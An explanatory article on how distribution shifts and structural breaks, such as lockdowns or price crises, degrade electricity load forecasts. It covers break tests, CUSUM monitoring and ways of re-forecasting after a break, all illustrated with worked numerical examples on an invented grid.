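# Distribution shift and regime change in forecasting models for critical infrastructure

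## What infrastructure forecasts are for and how a regime change breaks them

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a forecasting model and the data the model receives in use. It matters for critical infrastructure because the people who run power grids, water networks, railways and hospitals must commit fuel, staff and equipment before they know what demand will be. They rely on forecasts from models fitted to past data. Past data are usually a good guide, but a regime change, meaning an abrupt and lasting change in how the data arise, can make them misleading within days. If a government orders a lockdown or gas prices multiply, for example, the model keeps producing forecasts for conditions that no longer hold.

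### From a forecast to a running power station

Grid operators forecast load, the electricity demand on a grid at a given moment. The US energy regulator, FERC (2024), explains why in a staff primer. Only a small fraction of a day's national electricity consumption can be stored, and most consumers never see the hourly price, so they do not cut back when power is scarce. Supply therefore has to match demand at every moment. A gas-fired steam plant of 300 to 1,000 MW takes a fairly long time to start, while a gas turbine of 10 to 50 MW starts quickly but is expensive to run. To have a slow plant running tomorrow morning, an operator has to give the order today. It schedules power stations using a day-ahead forecast, which predicts tomorrow's load.

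ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, forecasts demand for each hour a day in advance. According to its *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use*, forecasters use the season, the day of the week and other factors, the biggest of which is weather. ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023) reports that they had long used hourly temperature, dew point, wind speed and cloud cover from eight cities, and were about to extend this to 23 cities and add rain, sunshine, wind direction and another measure of humidity. The extra cities help capture local differences in weather. Boston and Bedford, for example, are 15 miles apart, but their temperatures can differ by 30 degrees Fahrenheit.

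The last input is recent load. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026), a study of California's grid by researchers at the company Gramm AI, gives its models the previous 240 hours, enough to include a full week. It also allows for the two to six hours that buildings take to warm up or cool down after the weather changes. The forecaster then combines these inputs in a model. The fairly plain regression used in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and Hug, 2021) contains a trend, the month, the weekday, the hour, the current temperature, the temperatures of the last four hours and averages over the last three days, along with combinations of these.

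A demand forecast gives a number for each hour of the next day. ISO New England lowers its figures to allow for rooftop solar panels and energy-saving measures, and updates them at 6 and 10 a.m., according to its *Three-Day System Demand Forecast*. It publishes one version before the deadline for bids and offers in the day-ahead market, according to its *Real-Time Maps and Charts*.

The forecast then goes into an optimisation program. Chen (2024), in a public lecture on the software at PJM, the operator for much of the eastern United States, lists the load forecast among the inputs, and the energy and reserve that the grid should get, in megawatts, among the outputs. Stripped of transmission limits and the operating limits of each plant, the problem for one hour is:

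minimise Σ Cᵢ(gᵢ), subject to Σ gᵢ = L̂ and Σ rᵢ ≥ R

Here gᵢ is the output of power station i, Cᵢ its cost, rᵢ the capacity it holds in reserve, L̂ the load forecast and R the required operating reserve, the generating capacity held ready to cover forecast errors and failures. This version of the problem treats L̂ as a fixed number, and only R allows for forecast error. If an operator sizes R from past forecast errors, a regime change makes both L̂ and R unreliable.

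In New England, the reserve is typically 1,560 to 2,250 MW that can be delivered within ten minutes, plus about 625 MW within thirty, according to ISO New England's *What We Do*. Before the day begins, the operator chooses the plants that will provide it. During the day, its control room calls on power stations as load rises, starting with the cheapest offers, and makes small corrections every few seconds. If demand exceeds the forecast by enough to use some of the reserve, the control room can limit exports to neighbouring grids and ask the public to save electricity.

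### The size of an error and its direction

Forecasters usually score themselves by MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error. For each hour they take the gap between forecast and actual load, drop the sign, and divide by the actual load. Then they average over all n hours:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

On a system with a load of 50 GW, a 1% forecast error is 0.5 GW and a 5% error is 2.5 GW. Supplying 2.5 GW takes at least two of the largest steam plants in FERC's primer, or fifty gas turbines.

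Dropping the sign of an error hides whether the forecast was too high or too low, which matters a great deal to operators. When the forecast is too high, they start plants they did not need and sell the surplus at a poor price. This mostly wastes money. ISO New England warns that too much power on the lines can also damage equipment, but a control room can usually turn plants down. When the forecast is too low, the slow-starting plants have not been started, and the operator has to find power within minutes or hours. According to Hong and Lee, emergency purchases often cost more than $1,000 per MWh. If there is no power left to buy, the operator disconnects customers in rotation. FERC notes that errors in either direction also move wholesale prices.

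*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the forecast with the smallest squared error is not the cheapest one to schedule on. Generation costs $10 per MWh and each missing MWh costs $100. Demand is zero half the time and 2 MWh the other half. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 1 MWh. Scheduling on it costs $10 when demand is low and $110 when demand is high, an average of $60. A forecast of 1.1 MWh costs $11 or $101, an average of $56. By the paper's cost formula, the cheapest forecast is 2 MWh, at $20. In general, if a unit of shortfall costs u and a unit of surplus costs o, the operator should schedule for a level that demand stays below with probability u / (u + o). In the example, u is $90, because each missing unit also saves $10 of generation, and o is $10, so the probability is 90%.

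Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid with six generators and three batteries. They generated 10,000 load forecasts with errors of up to 10% in either direction, then computed the cost of scheduling from each forecast and correcting the schedule once the actual load was known. Forecasts that were too low cost more than forecasts that were too high by the same amount. They then trained models to minimise this cost instead of squared error. With a neural network, the extra cost compared with a perfect forecast fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, even though the forecasts became slightly less accurate, with MAPE rising from 5.36% to 5.49%. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) reports a similar result from an IEEE forecasting competition, where forecasting load too low had an asymmetric effect on the final cost.

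The exact size of the penalty is less certain. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a 1997 study which concluded that reducing the error below 5% brings no noticeable further saving, which seems hard to reconcile with an extra cost of 22% at an error of 5.4%. The discrepancy may partly reflect how much slack a grid has. In the simulation, the same kind of error added little cost in the morning, when the batteries were full and the generators could easily adjust, but much more between 3 and 7 p.m., when neither was true.

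Deliberately forecasting high also has limits. When Hong and Lee trained models to avoid large shortfalls, some of the apparent gain came from raising the whole schedule, which in one case increased the average excess from 109 MW to 1,862 MW. They call this "fake safety". In practice, the size of such a margin is also based on past data, which a regime change makes unreliable.

### How the data can change

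An invented grid helps to keep the types of change apart. In winter its load is 40 GW at 15 °C, and each degree below that adds 1 GW of heating:

load = 40 + 1 × (15 − temperature)

An analyst fits this line to data from several winters in which the temperature never fell below −5 °C, and it fits perfectly. Any later difference between those winters and the conditions in which the operator uses the model, such as a lockdown, is a distribution shift.

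A structural break is a change in a model's true parameters at some date, here the 40 or the 1. If a smelter closes for good in March, the 40 falls in March. A level shift, which econometricians also call a location shift, is a structural break in the long-run mean of a series. For example, a long lockdown shuts offices and factories, and load drops by 5 GW at every temperature. In a relation shift, which machine-learning papers call concept drift, the same inputs lead to a different outcome. If households turn down their heaters in a price crisis, for example, a degree of cold adds only 0.6 GW instead of 1.

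In covariate shift, the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, but the inputs move to values that are rare or absent in the training data. Suppose backup electric heaters on this grid have always switched on below −5 °C, so that each further degree of cold adds 2 GW of demand. The analyst's line doesn't reflect this, and nobody notices until the temperature falls to −15 °C one night.

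| Change | Temperature | Forecast | Actual load | Error as a share of actual load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 °C | 50 GW | 50 GW | 0% |
| Level shift (40 becomes 35) | 5 °C | 50 GW | 45 GW | 11.1% too high |
| Relation shift (1 becomes 0.6) | 5 °C | 50 GW | 46 GW | 8.7% too high |
| Covariate shift (record cold) | −15 °C | 70 GW | 80 GW | 12.5% too low |

The joint distribution of inputs and load is P(inputs) × P(load given inputs). Covariate shift alters the first factor and relation shift the second. The categories overlap, because the level shift in the table changes load at the same temperature and so also alters the second factor. The three shifts still produce different errors. After the level shift, the model is 5 GW too high in every hour. After the relation shift, the error is zero at 15 °C and grows as the weather gets colder. Under covariate shift, there is no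 error until the temperature leaves the old range, but the error can then be the largest of the three and in the dangerous direction.

The speed and duration of a change also matter. According to Hong and Lee, California has more than 17 GW of solar panels on customers' premises. As owners add more, the midday dip in the load that the grid must serve changes from year to year. A model refitted every few months can more or less keep up with this gradual drift, because each refit has only a little to correct. Refitting cannot correct for an abrupt break right away. On the day after a lockdown begins, for example, nearly all the available data come from before it.

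A one-off outlier differs from a break because the relationship the model learned still holds. ISO New England describes a July when an unforeseen cool spell reached the region and demand quickly fell far below what the control room had planned for. The weather forecast was wrong, but nothing suggests that the link between weather and demand had changed, so refitting the model to that week would have made it worse. On the first day, a break and an outlier both appear as one large error. A forecaster who refits the model after an outlier is fitting noise, but if the error came from a break and the model is left unchanged, the same error will return the next day.

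These problems are not limited to electricity, but electricity is the best documented sector, partly because operators such as ISO New England publish forecast and actual load side by side. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) names four documented failures, three of which concern power grids. The fourth comes from hospitals, where models that monitor intensive-care patients for sepsis have proved brittle in use. Those models predict what will happen to a patient rather than how many patients will arrive, so the case is related to demand forecasting but is not an example of it. Transport and water can illustrate the same mechanism, although the examples here are not measured forecast failures. A lockdown takes commuters off trains and moves daytime water use from offices to homes, so a model of ridership or water demand fitted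 to earlier years faces a level shift and a relation shift at once.

### Why a good score on past data says little

Before a model goes into use, its developers test it on data they kept back from fitting. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fitted their models to data from 2004 to 2006 and tested them on data from 2007. The score is an average error over the held-out period, and it predicts the error in use only if the conditions of use resemble that period, which they do not after a break. In the invented grid above, the analyst's line would have had 0% error on any held-out winter of the old kind, but would then have been off by 11% in the lockdown and 12.5% in the record cold.

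Even when the test period includes a crisis, the average error can hide it. Suppose a model is wrong by 1.5% in ordinary hours and by 15% during a three-day storm. Its MAPE for the year is 1.61%. A second model that is wrong by 1.7% in every hour, including during the storm, scores worse, but most operators would be far better off with it. Hong and Lee move through the data from November 2023 to November 2025 step by step, always forecasting the next stretch from what came before. This imitates daily use more closely, but it still covers only the conditions that occurred in those two years.

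Zhao and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks for time-series forecasting share this weakness. They point to the 2020 lockdowns, when well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size, and to the Texas storm of February 2021, when models with low held-out error faced record heating demand, frozen power stations and failing sensors at the same time. The Texas storm tests forecasting less cleanly than the lockdowns do, because frozen plants cut supply whatever the forecast was. The usual robustness checks also miss this weakness, because they add random noise to the inputs or delete some values at random, whereas a storm pushes many variables the same way for days.

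Their alternative is to build the bad event into the test. The tester takes a normal stretch of data, applies a specified disturbance, such as a demand surge of a given size and length combined with a given rate of sensor failure, and reports the error for each severity instead of one average. This is a position paper, and its case rests on argument and on failures that others documented. The method can only test scenarios that somebody has thought of. But it would have exposed the flaw in the analyst's line if the tester had known about the backup heaters, because a single trial at −15 °C would have shown a shortfall of 10 GW despite the line's perfect score.

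## Why a level shift causes lasting errors, and how breaks are detected

When the lockdown on the invented grid cut load by 5 GW, the analyst's line was 5 GW too high in every hour because temperature was its only input. Operators' models also use recent load, so their forecasts follow a fall in demand part of the way, but they never fully catch up. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have built a theory of forecast failure around the reason for this lasting error.

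Forecast failure here means that a model forecasts much less accurately than its fit to past data suggested. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call level shifts "the key culprit" in forecast failure. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, assume that every model is wrong in many ways and that the world occasionally shifts abruptly. These assumptions are weaker than those of traditional forecasting theory, which assumed that the model represents the process well and that the process stays much the same. Under the traditional assumptions, the model that best fits past data is the natural one to forecast with.

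### The algebra of a level shift

Suppose a grid's average load on day t, y(t), hovers around a long-run mean m:

y(t) = m + r × (y(t−1) − m) + noise

Here r, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of yesterday's gap from the mean that carries over to today, and the noise averages zero. With m = 50 GW and r = 0.8, a load of 55 GW today gives a forecast of 54 GW for tomorrow and 53.2 GW for the day after. In general, the forecast made on day T for h days ahead is

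m + r^h × (y(T) − m)

Now let the mean move to m\* while the forecaster keeps the old model. Load heads for the new mean, so its expected value h days ahead is

m\* + r^h × (y(T) − m\*)

Subtracting the forecast from this gives the expected error:

(1 − r^h) × (m\* − m)

The formula does not include today's load, y(T), so the expected error for a given horizon is the same whether the forecaster makes the prediction the day after the shift or a year later. If the mean falls from 50 to 45 GW, load averages 1 GW below the day-ahead forecast, since (1 − 0.8) × (−5) = −1. For a forecast seven days ahead, the expected error is (1 − 0.8⁷) × (−5), or about −3.95 GW.

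Suppose load stood at 50 GW when the shift came. The next day it is 49 GW on average, against a forecast of 50 GW. The day after, it is 48.2 GW, against a forecast of 49.2 GW. Months later load has settled at 45 GW, but the model still forecasts 46 GW for the next day and 48.95 GW for a week ahead. It keeps forecasting a recovery that doesn't happen. Castle and colleagues write that a model of this kind "always corrects back to the old equilibrium". *Forecasting* (2020), a wide survey of the field, describes such models as ubiquitous.

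A change in r has a much milder effect. If r becomes s and the mean stays the same, the expected error is (s^h − r^h) × (y(T) − m), which depends on today's load. For example, if r falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when load is 54 GW, the old model forecasts 53.2 GW for tomorrow and the true expected value is 52 GW, so the forecast is 1.2 GW too high. At 46 GW it is 1.2 GW too low. These errors average zero because load averages m, but they widen the spread of forecast errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 GW, the typical day-ahead error (the root mean squared error) rises from 1 GW to about 1.06 GW, compared with 1.41 GW after the level shift.

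Clements and Hendry generalise this by listing seven sources of forecast error, including changed means, other changed coefficients, mistakes in the model's form, bad measurements and plain noise. They sort these by whether the resulting error averages zero. A model that was exactly right until the break still fails after it. Leaving out a relevant variable makes a model less accurate, but if that variable's mean does not change, the model does no worse in use than it did on past data.

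The result about r holds only if each input enters as a deviation from its own mean, so it needs some care when applied to a grid. Around an average winter temperature of 5 °C, the grid's equation was load = 50 + 1 × (5 − temperature). When households turned down their heaters in the price crisis, the response to cold fell from 1 to 0.6 GW per degree, and the equation became load = 46 + 0.6 × (5 − temperature). This relation shift therefore included a level shift of 4 GW. Clements and Hendry allow for this when they say that a change in a coefficient other than the mean may or may not bias the forecasts.

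Forecast errors that average zero can also be expensive. If r rises instead of falling, the forecasts are too low on days of high load, when a power shortage costs most, and a surplus on low-load days doesn't make up for that. The theory's main case doesn't cover the record cold night, because no parameter changed.

The theory comes from macroeconomics, where the data are mostly quarterly and the standard examples are recessions. Its algebra also applies to electricity load, but only grid data can show how often level shifts cause forecast failures there. Even in economics, *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) argues that many documented failures seem to come from instability that lasted for only a small part of the sample. Slow change can also harm forecasts, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain their research to the public.

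### Testing past data for a break

The documentation of *strucchange*, a package for the statistical language R, distinguishes between testing past data for a break, monitoring new data as they come in, and dating a change once there is evidence of one. Most of the econometric literature concerns past data.

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. The analyst picks a date, fits the model once to all n observations, then fits it separately to the data before and after that date. Two separate fits always leave smaller errors than one common fit. If nothing changed, the improvement should be small. With S for the sum of squared errors from the common fit, S₁ and S₂ for the sums from the two separate fits, and k for the number of parameters in the model, the statistic is

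F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Suppose load has independent daily noise with a standard deviation of 2 GW, and an order to close offices lowers its mean from 50 to 45 GW. The analyst has 20 days of data from each side of the order, and the model's only parameter is the mean. S₁ + S₂ will be about 152 and S about 402, so F will be about 250 / 4 = 62.5. If there were no break, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time, so a value of 62.5 is very strong evidence of one.

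Chow's test suits a lockdown because a government order sets the date. It is much less suitable when the analyst picks the date by looking at a chart for where the line seems to bend. That date is the one most favourable to finding a break, and the ordinary critical value does not account for the search. Even when the date comes from outside the data, a large F statistic may reflect a change at some other time, as Boldea and Hall (2025) point out in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

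If the date is unknown, which *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls the most likely case in practice, the analyst can compute F for every candidate date and keep the largest value:

sup-F = the maximum of F(T₁) over all dates T₁ from 0.15n to 0.85n

Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large this maximum gets by chance. With one parameter and a large sample, the 1% critical value is 6.63 for a known break date. For a search across dates, it is 12.16, according to Hansen's forecasting lectures, *Structural Breaks* (2012).

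Andrews's higher critical values do not always prevent false positives. Hansen applied a version of the test to a seven-parameter model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. He then kept the model's inputs fixed and repeatedly simulated outcomes with no break. A statistic that large appeared in 10.6% of the simulations, which made the evidence for a break much weaker. This happens partly because Andrews's critical values assume stable inputs. If the weather changes but the relationship between weather and load does not, the test can still detect a break. Boldea and Hall recommend simulating the critical values every time.

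Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, their procedure chooses the dates that make the total squared error as small as possible when the model has separate parameters in each segment. Brute force would be hopeless here: ignoring any minimum spacing, there are more than 50 billion ways to place five breaks in a year of daily data. But those data contain only 66,795 possible segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then search efficiently for the best combination. The analyst still needs to decide how many breaks there are:

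1. Test the hypothesis of no break against that of any number up to a maximum, usually five. If the test does not reject, treat the model as stable.
2. Otherwise, start with one break, search each segment for one more, and test whether the best addition reduces the squared error by more than chance would.
3. Repeat with one more break each time until the test no longer rejects.

Boldea and Hall advise a significance level of 1% for each test, which keeps the chance of a false positive in the whole sequence to about 5%. The first step matters for infrastructure because disruptions are often temporary. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that a test for a single break can miss two breaks if the first and third regimes are the same. A lockdown from March to June would create this pattern if load then returned to its old level.

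Simulations cited by Casini and Perron show that the power of one family of tests can fall to zero as the shift in the mean grows. These tests estimate the noise on the assumption that no break occurred, so a large shift inflates the noise estimate and makes the break harder to detect.

Small breaks are harder to date than large ones. For a shift in the mean of d standard deviations with independent noise, Bai's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 11/d² observations on either side of the estimated date. That is about two days for the 5 GW fall with 2 GW of noise, but 44 days for a shift of half a standard deviation. Even these intervals may be too narrow. When Hansen dated a fall in the variance of US growth to 1983, Bai's method gave an interval of three quarters of a year, and a more conservative method gave thirteen years.

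For an operator, the biggest limitation of the sup-F search is that it can't place a break near the end of the sample. It leaves out the first and last 15% of possible break dates because a model fitted to so few observations is too unreliable for comparison. In a year of daily data, this excludes roughly the last 55 days, which are the days a forecaster most needs to know about. Hansen describes a separate test by Andrews for this period, which compares the errors of the last few observations with those of every earlier stretch of the same length.

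All the tests so far need a model with a few interpretable parameters, which a neural network lacks. An analyst can still test the network's forecast errors. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) describes tests for a break in the average loss from these errors. These tests work even with models known to be wrong, and they can also detect a change in the variance.

### Monitoring errors as they arrive

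A control room gets new data every day and can't wait for a complete sample before checking for breaks. The usual tool for live monitoring is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024), a study of ten European markets, lists Page among the pioneers of break detection.

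The forecaster first divides each error by the standard deviation of errors in a stable period. Call the result z(t), positive when load is above the forecast. Two running sums then start at zero:

U(t) = max(0, U(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

D(t) = max(0, D(t−1) − z(t) − 0.5)

U grows when load keeps exceeding the forecast, and D grows when it keeps falling short. The 0.5 is the allowance, which is subtracted from both sums at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. The alarm triggers when either sum reaches a threshold, here 5.

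Suppose a harsher lockdown lowers the mean by 10 GW. With r = 0.8 and noise of 1 GW, the day-ahead error averages −2 GW, or two standard deviations. The errors might then run as follows:

| Day | Standardised error z | Sum D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two days before the break | 0.4 | 0 |
| One day before | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| First day of lockdown | −1.6 | 1.5 |
| Second day | −2.3 | 3.3 |
| Third day | −1.9 | 4.7 |
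| Fourth day | −2.2 | 6.4 (alarm) |

For a shift of d standard deviations, the sum grows by d − 0.5 per step on average, so it needs roughly 5 / (d − 0.5) steps to reach the threshold. Here that is 3.3 days, or four in practice. With the original fall of 5 GW, the average error is one standard deviation and the delay is about ten days. Detecting the loss of a tenth of the grid's load takes this long because the model partly adjusts to it. The model uses yesterday's load, which already contains most of the fall, so only 1 GW of the 5 GW appears in the day-ahead error that the monitor tracks.

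CUSUM also helps distinguish a break from an outlier. A single error of four standard deviations raises the sum from zero to 3.5, and the sum then falls back to zero over about a week if the next errors are small. A persistent error of one standard deviation, however, will trigger the alarm. If the shift is half a standard deviation or less, the sum has no upward drift and crosses the threshold only by chance.

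A lower threshold brings the alarm forward but also lets noise set it off more often. A standard approximation for the average number of steps until one of the sums reaches a threshold H is

(e^(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²), where D = d − 0.5 and b = H + 1.166

(This D is the average growth per step, not the running sum above.) Setting d to zero gives the time to a false alarm, which is then halved because noise can trigger either sum. For three thresholds, the results are:

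| Threshold | Average days between false alarms | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 2 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 days | 3.9 days |
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 days | 3.2 days |
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 days | 2.6 days |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 speeds up detection by about four days for the smaller shift and little more than one day for the larger, but it produces eight times as many false alarms. Each false alarm may lead someone to refit a sound model to noise. False alarms also become more frequent as more series are monitored. An operator who monitors each of the 24 hours separately at a threshold of 5 would get one about every 20 days if the hours were independent.

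These figures also assume that errors are independent from one day to the next, which is often untrue of forecast errors. A badly forecast warm spell, for instance, can produce errors of the same sign all week. CUSUM detects such runs, so false alarms will then be more frequent than in the table. The forecaster can compensate by raising the threshold, or can choose it by running CUSUM on past errors from a few years with no apparent level shift.

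### Drift detectors in machine learning

The drift detectors that machine-learning engineers use are closely related to these tests. The Page-Hinkley detector is a CUSUM that uses the running average of the series so far instead of a fixed target. This is useful when nobody knows the normal error level in advance, but the running average gradually moves toward the new level after a shift, so the detector can miss a slow change.

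ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, resembles the search behind sup-F. It keeps a window of recent values, compares the averages of the older and newer parts for many possible splits, and drops the older part when the two differ by too much. In its basic version, for values between 0 and 1, "too much" means more than

√[ ln(4n / δ) / (2q) ], where 1/q = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the older and newer parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerated false-alarm rate. With 100 old values, 20 new ones and δ = 0.05, the two averages must differ by 0.52, more than half the possible range. Later versions use the variance of the data to set a tighter limit. Even so, ADWIN is better suited to streams with thousands of values than to a daily load series.

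Engineers often feed such detectors the absolute error, which discards the error's direction, although that matters a great deal to an operator, and weakens the signal. A shift of one standard deviation in the signed errors raises the average absolute error by only about 0.6 of the absolute error's standard deviation. But a detector that uses absolute errors can catch a change like the one in r, which leaves the average signed error at zero.

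### Why detection is not foresight

Every method in this section needs data from after the break. A forecast issued just before a lockdown is therefore wrong whatever monitoring is in place, and Clements and Hendry note that when a break comes after a forecast is issued, even methods designed to adapt quickly do no better than ordinary ones. If load on the invented grid falls by 5 GW and detection takes ten days, the operator will have scheduled about 240 GWh of unused electricity by the time the alarm sounds. If load rose by 5 GW instead, the operator would have to find that much extra electricity at short notice.

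Clements and Hendry note that, in their taxonomy, the breaks that harm forecasts most are also the easiest to detect, because errors with a constant sign add up. But this only helps detect a break after it has happened. To foresee one, a forecaster needs information from outside the series, such as a government's announcement or a factory's closing date. Even that information usually gives the date of the break but not its size. In October 1941, economists wrote in a passage quoted by Castle and colleagues that relations from 1935–39 "may not exist at all today". They could see that their models were unreliable but had no new data from which to estimate better ones.

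A forecaster can tell from an alarm that errors no longer average zero, but not which parameter changed or whether the change will last. On the invented grid, the obvious repair of using average load over the ten days since the break as the new mean would set it 1.8 GW too high. Load was still falling for most of those days, so the average is about 46.8 GW.

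## How to forecast after a break

On the invented grid, a forecaster whose monitor has just detected a lockdown has about ten days of data from the new regime and several years from the old one, but must still issue the next day-ahead forecast. The forecaster can change the data used to fit the model, correct the forecasts directly, or model the cause of the break. All of these can reduce the bias the break caused, but most also make the forecasts noisier.

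### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that refitting a model with some data from before a break can give a lower squared forecast error than discarding all of that data. A model refitted to only a handful of new observations is unbiased but noisy. Adding some old data introduces bias, but it can reduce the squared error from noise by more than the bias increases it.

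The simplest case is a mean. Suppose the forecaster has n₂ observations since the break, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the mean moved by c. If the forecaster adds n₁ old observations and averages them all, the old ones pull the average away from the new mean by their share of the sample times c. The expected squared error of the estimated mean is

[n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)]² × c² + σ² / (n₁ + n₂)

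With five observations from after the break, σ = 2 and a shift of 1 in the mean, estimating the new mean from those five alone gives a mean squared error of 4/5 = 0.8. Adding five observations from before the break lowers the error to 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the shift is 3 instead, adding the same five old observations raises the error from 0.8 to 2.25 + 0.4 = 2.65.

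The share of old data that minimises this expression is

σ² / (2 × n₂ × c²)

For the shift of 1, old data's share is 40%, or about three old observations alongside the five new ones. For the shift of 3, it is 4%, which rounds to no old observations. If the formula gives 100% or more, the forecaster should keep all the old data. Pesaran and Timmermann add that old data should make up a larger share if the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

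For a lockdown that cuts load by 5 GW, with noise of 2 GW, the formula puts the best share of old data at 1.6% after five days, so the forecaster should estimate the new mean from new data alone. Real load models have many more parameters, and the best share grows roughly in proportion to their number. With 20 parameters it would be about 32%. To have fewer parameters to estimate from the new data, the forecaster can keep the weather and weekday effects estimated from the old data and re-estimate only the mean, provided the lockdown left those effects unchanged.

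In practice the forecaster knows neither the size of the break nor, often, its date. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also tried cross-validation. This method holds back the most recent quarter of the data, forecasts it with models fitted from many different starting dates, and keeps the starting date that gave the smallest error. Another method averages the forecasts from all the starting dates. They compared the methods on 5,000 simulated samples for each kind of break. With 100 observations and a break halfway through, the squared forecast errors, as a percentage of the error from using all the data, were:

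| Simulated change | Data since estimated break | Best-share formula | Cross-validation | Average over windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102 | 102 | 103 | 103 |
| Effect of an input rises by half | 86 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Effect of an input doubles | 49 | 50 | 49 | 55 |
| Noise quadruples, nothing else changes | 110 | 110 | 103 | 104 |

The formula is optimal in theory, but it needs estimates of the break's date and size. Both estimates are poor, so here the formula did no better than using only the data since the estimated break. Cross-validation can do worse than that when the break is recent. When the input's effect doubled after 75 of the 100 observations, using only the data since the estimated break cut the error to 40%, while cross-validation cut it only to 56%. Cross-validation had to reserve 25 observations for testing and at least ten for fitting, so it could not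 choose a window that excluded all the old data. An operator a week into a lockdown also has too little new data for both fitting and testing.

None of these simulated breaks changed the long-run mean of the series, so the table doesn't show how well the methods forecast after a level shift. In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (2005), the same two economists found that for models that forecast a series from its past values, the best window also depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

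Once a temporary disruption such as a lockdown ends and load returns to its old level, the data from before the disruption become useful again and the data from during it become misleading. A forecaster who always starts the window at the latest break would then discard years of relevant data.

### When a break is worth modelling

The error formula also shows when using all the data is as good as using only the new data. The two are equal when

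c = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a test on this idea. Unlike an ordinary break test, which checks only for a change, theirs checks whether the change was large enough for a forecast from post-break data to beat one from the full sample.

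If the date of the break is known, the break has to exceed one standard error. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, the required size is 2.99 standard errors for a break 15% of the way through the sample, 1.95 at the midpoint and 1.18 at 85%. An early break has to be larger because break searches exclude the start of the sample, so they tend to date an early break too late and discard good data. They tend to date a late break too early, which leaves a few old observations in the window, but these do little harm and may even help.

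With 100 days of data and 2 GW of independent noise, those thresholds are about 1.7, 0.8 and 0.7 GW. The lockdown's 5 GW effect is well above all three, while a factory closure that cuts load by 0.5 GW is below them. If the factory announced the date, the threshold at the midpoint would fall to 0.4 GW, and modelling the closure would be worthwhile.

The test also accounts for the conditions being forecast. When households on the invented grid turned down their heaters, demand fell by 4 GW at 5 °C and stayed the same at 15 °C, so a forecaster could safely ignore the change in heating on a mild day.

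Boot and Pick applied their test for breaks that matter for forecasting to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using ten years of data at a time. With a model that used one past value, Andrews's sup-F type of test found a break in 21.9% of the samples, and theirs found one in 10.2%. With six past values, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. They report that acting only on the breaks their test found made forecasts more accurate on average. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, however, the two tests found about the same number of breaks. These results fit the view that forecasters can ignore many small breaks but not a sudden large one, although monthly economic series are only a rough guide to hourly load.

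### Correcting the forecast directly

Clements, Hendry and Castle favour remedies that keep the old parameters unchanged. One is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the earlier autoregression, where r = 0.8 and the mean fell from 50 to 45 GW, load eventually settles around 45 GW while the model keeps forecasting around 46 GW. The latest error is then −1 GW on average, and adding it lowers the next forecast to around 45 GW.

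Differencing removes the mean from the model altogether. Subtracting yesterday's equation from today's cancels m and leaves

y(t) − y(t−1) = r × (y(t−1) − y(t−2)) + noise(t) − noise(t−1)

The forecast for tomorrow is therefore

y(T) + r × (y(T) − y(T−1))

One day ahead, the differenced forecast equals the intercept-corrected forecast. From the second day after the break, its bias is zero. Its error is tomorrow's noise minus today's, because the method treats today's noise as part of the shift, and this doubles the error variance from σ² to 2σ². The old model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus σ², so differencing reduces the expected squared error only if that bias is larger than σ.

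Suppose the noise is 0.6 GW. After the 5 GW fall, the old model has a bias of 1 GW and a squared error of 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, compared with 0.72 for differencing. After a fall of 2 GW, the old model's bias is only 0.4 GW and its squared error is 0.52, which is lower than the 0.72 for differencing. The two methods have equal squared errors after a fall of 3 GW.

An even simpler rule is to forecast no change from today. While load is still falling, this rule lags behind, by 0.8 GW on the second day of the lockdown and 0.64 GW on the third. Once load has settled, it has no bias and a variance of 2σ² / (1 + r), which is only 11% more than σ² when r = 0.8. It also holds up much better over longer horizons. Expected squared errors after load has settled are:

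| Forecast | One day ahead | Seven days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model, if no break had occurred | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Old model after the 5 GW fall | 1.36 | 16.6 |
| Differenced model | 0.72 | 6.6 |
| No change from today | 0.40 | 1.6 |

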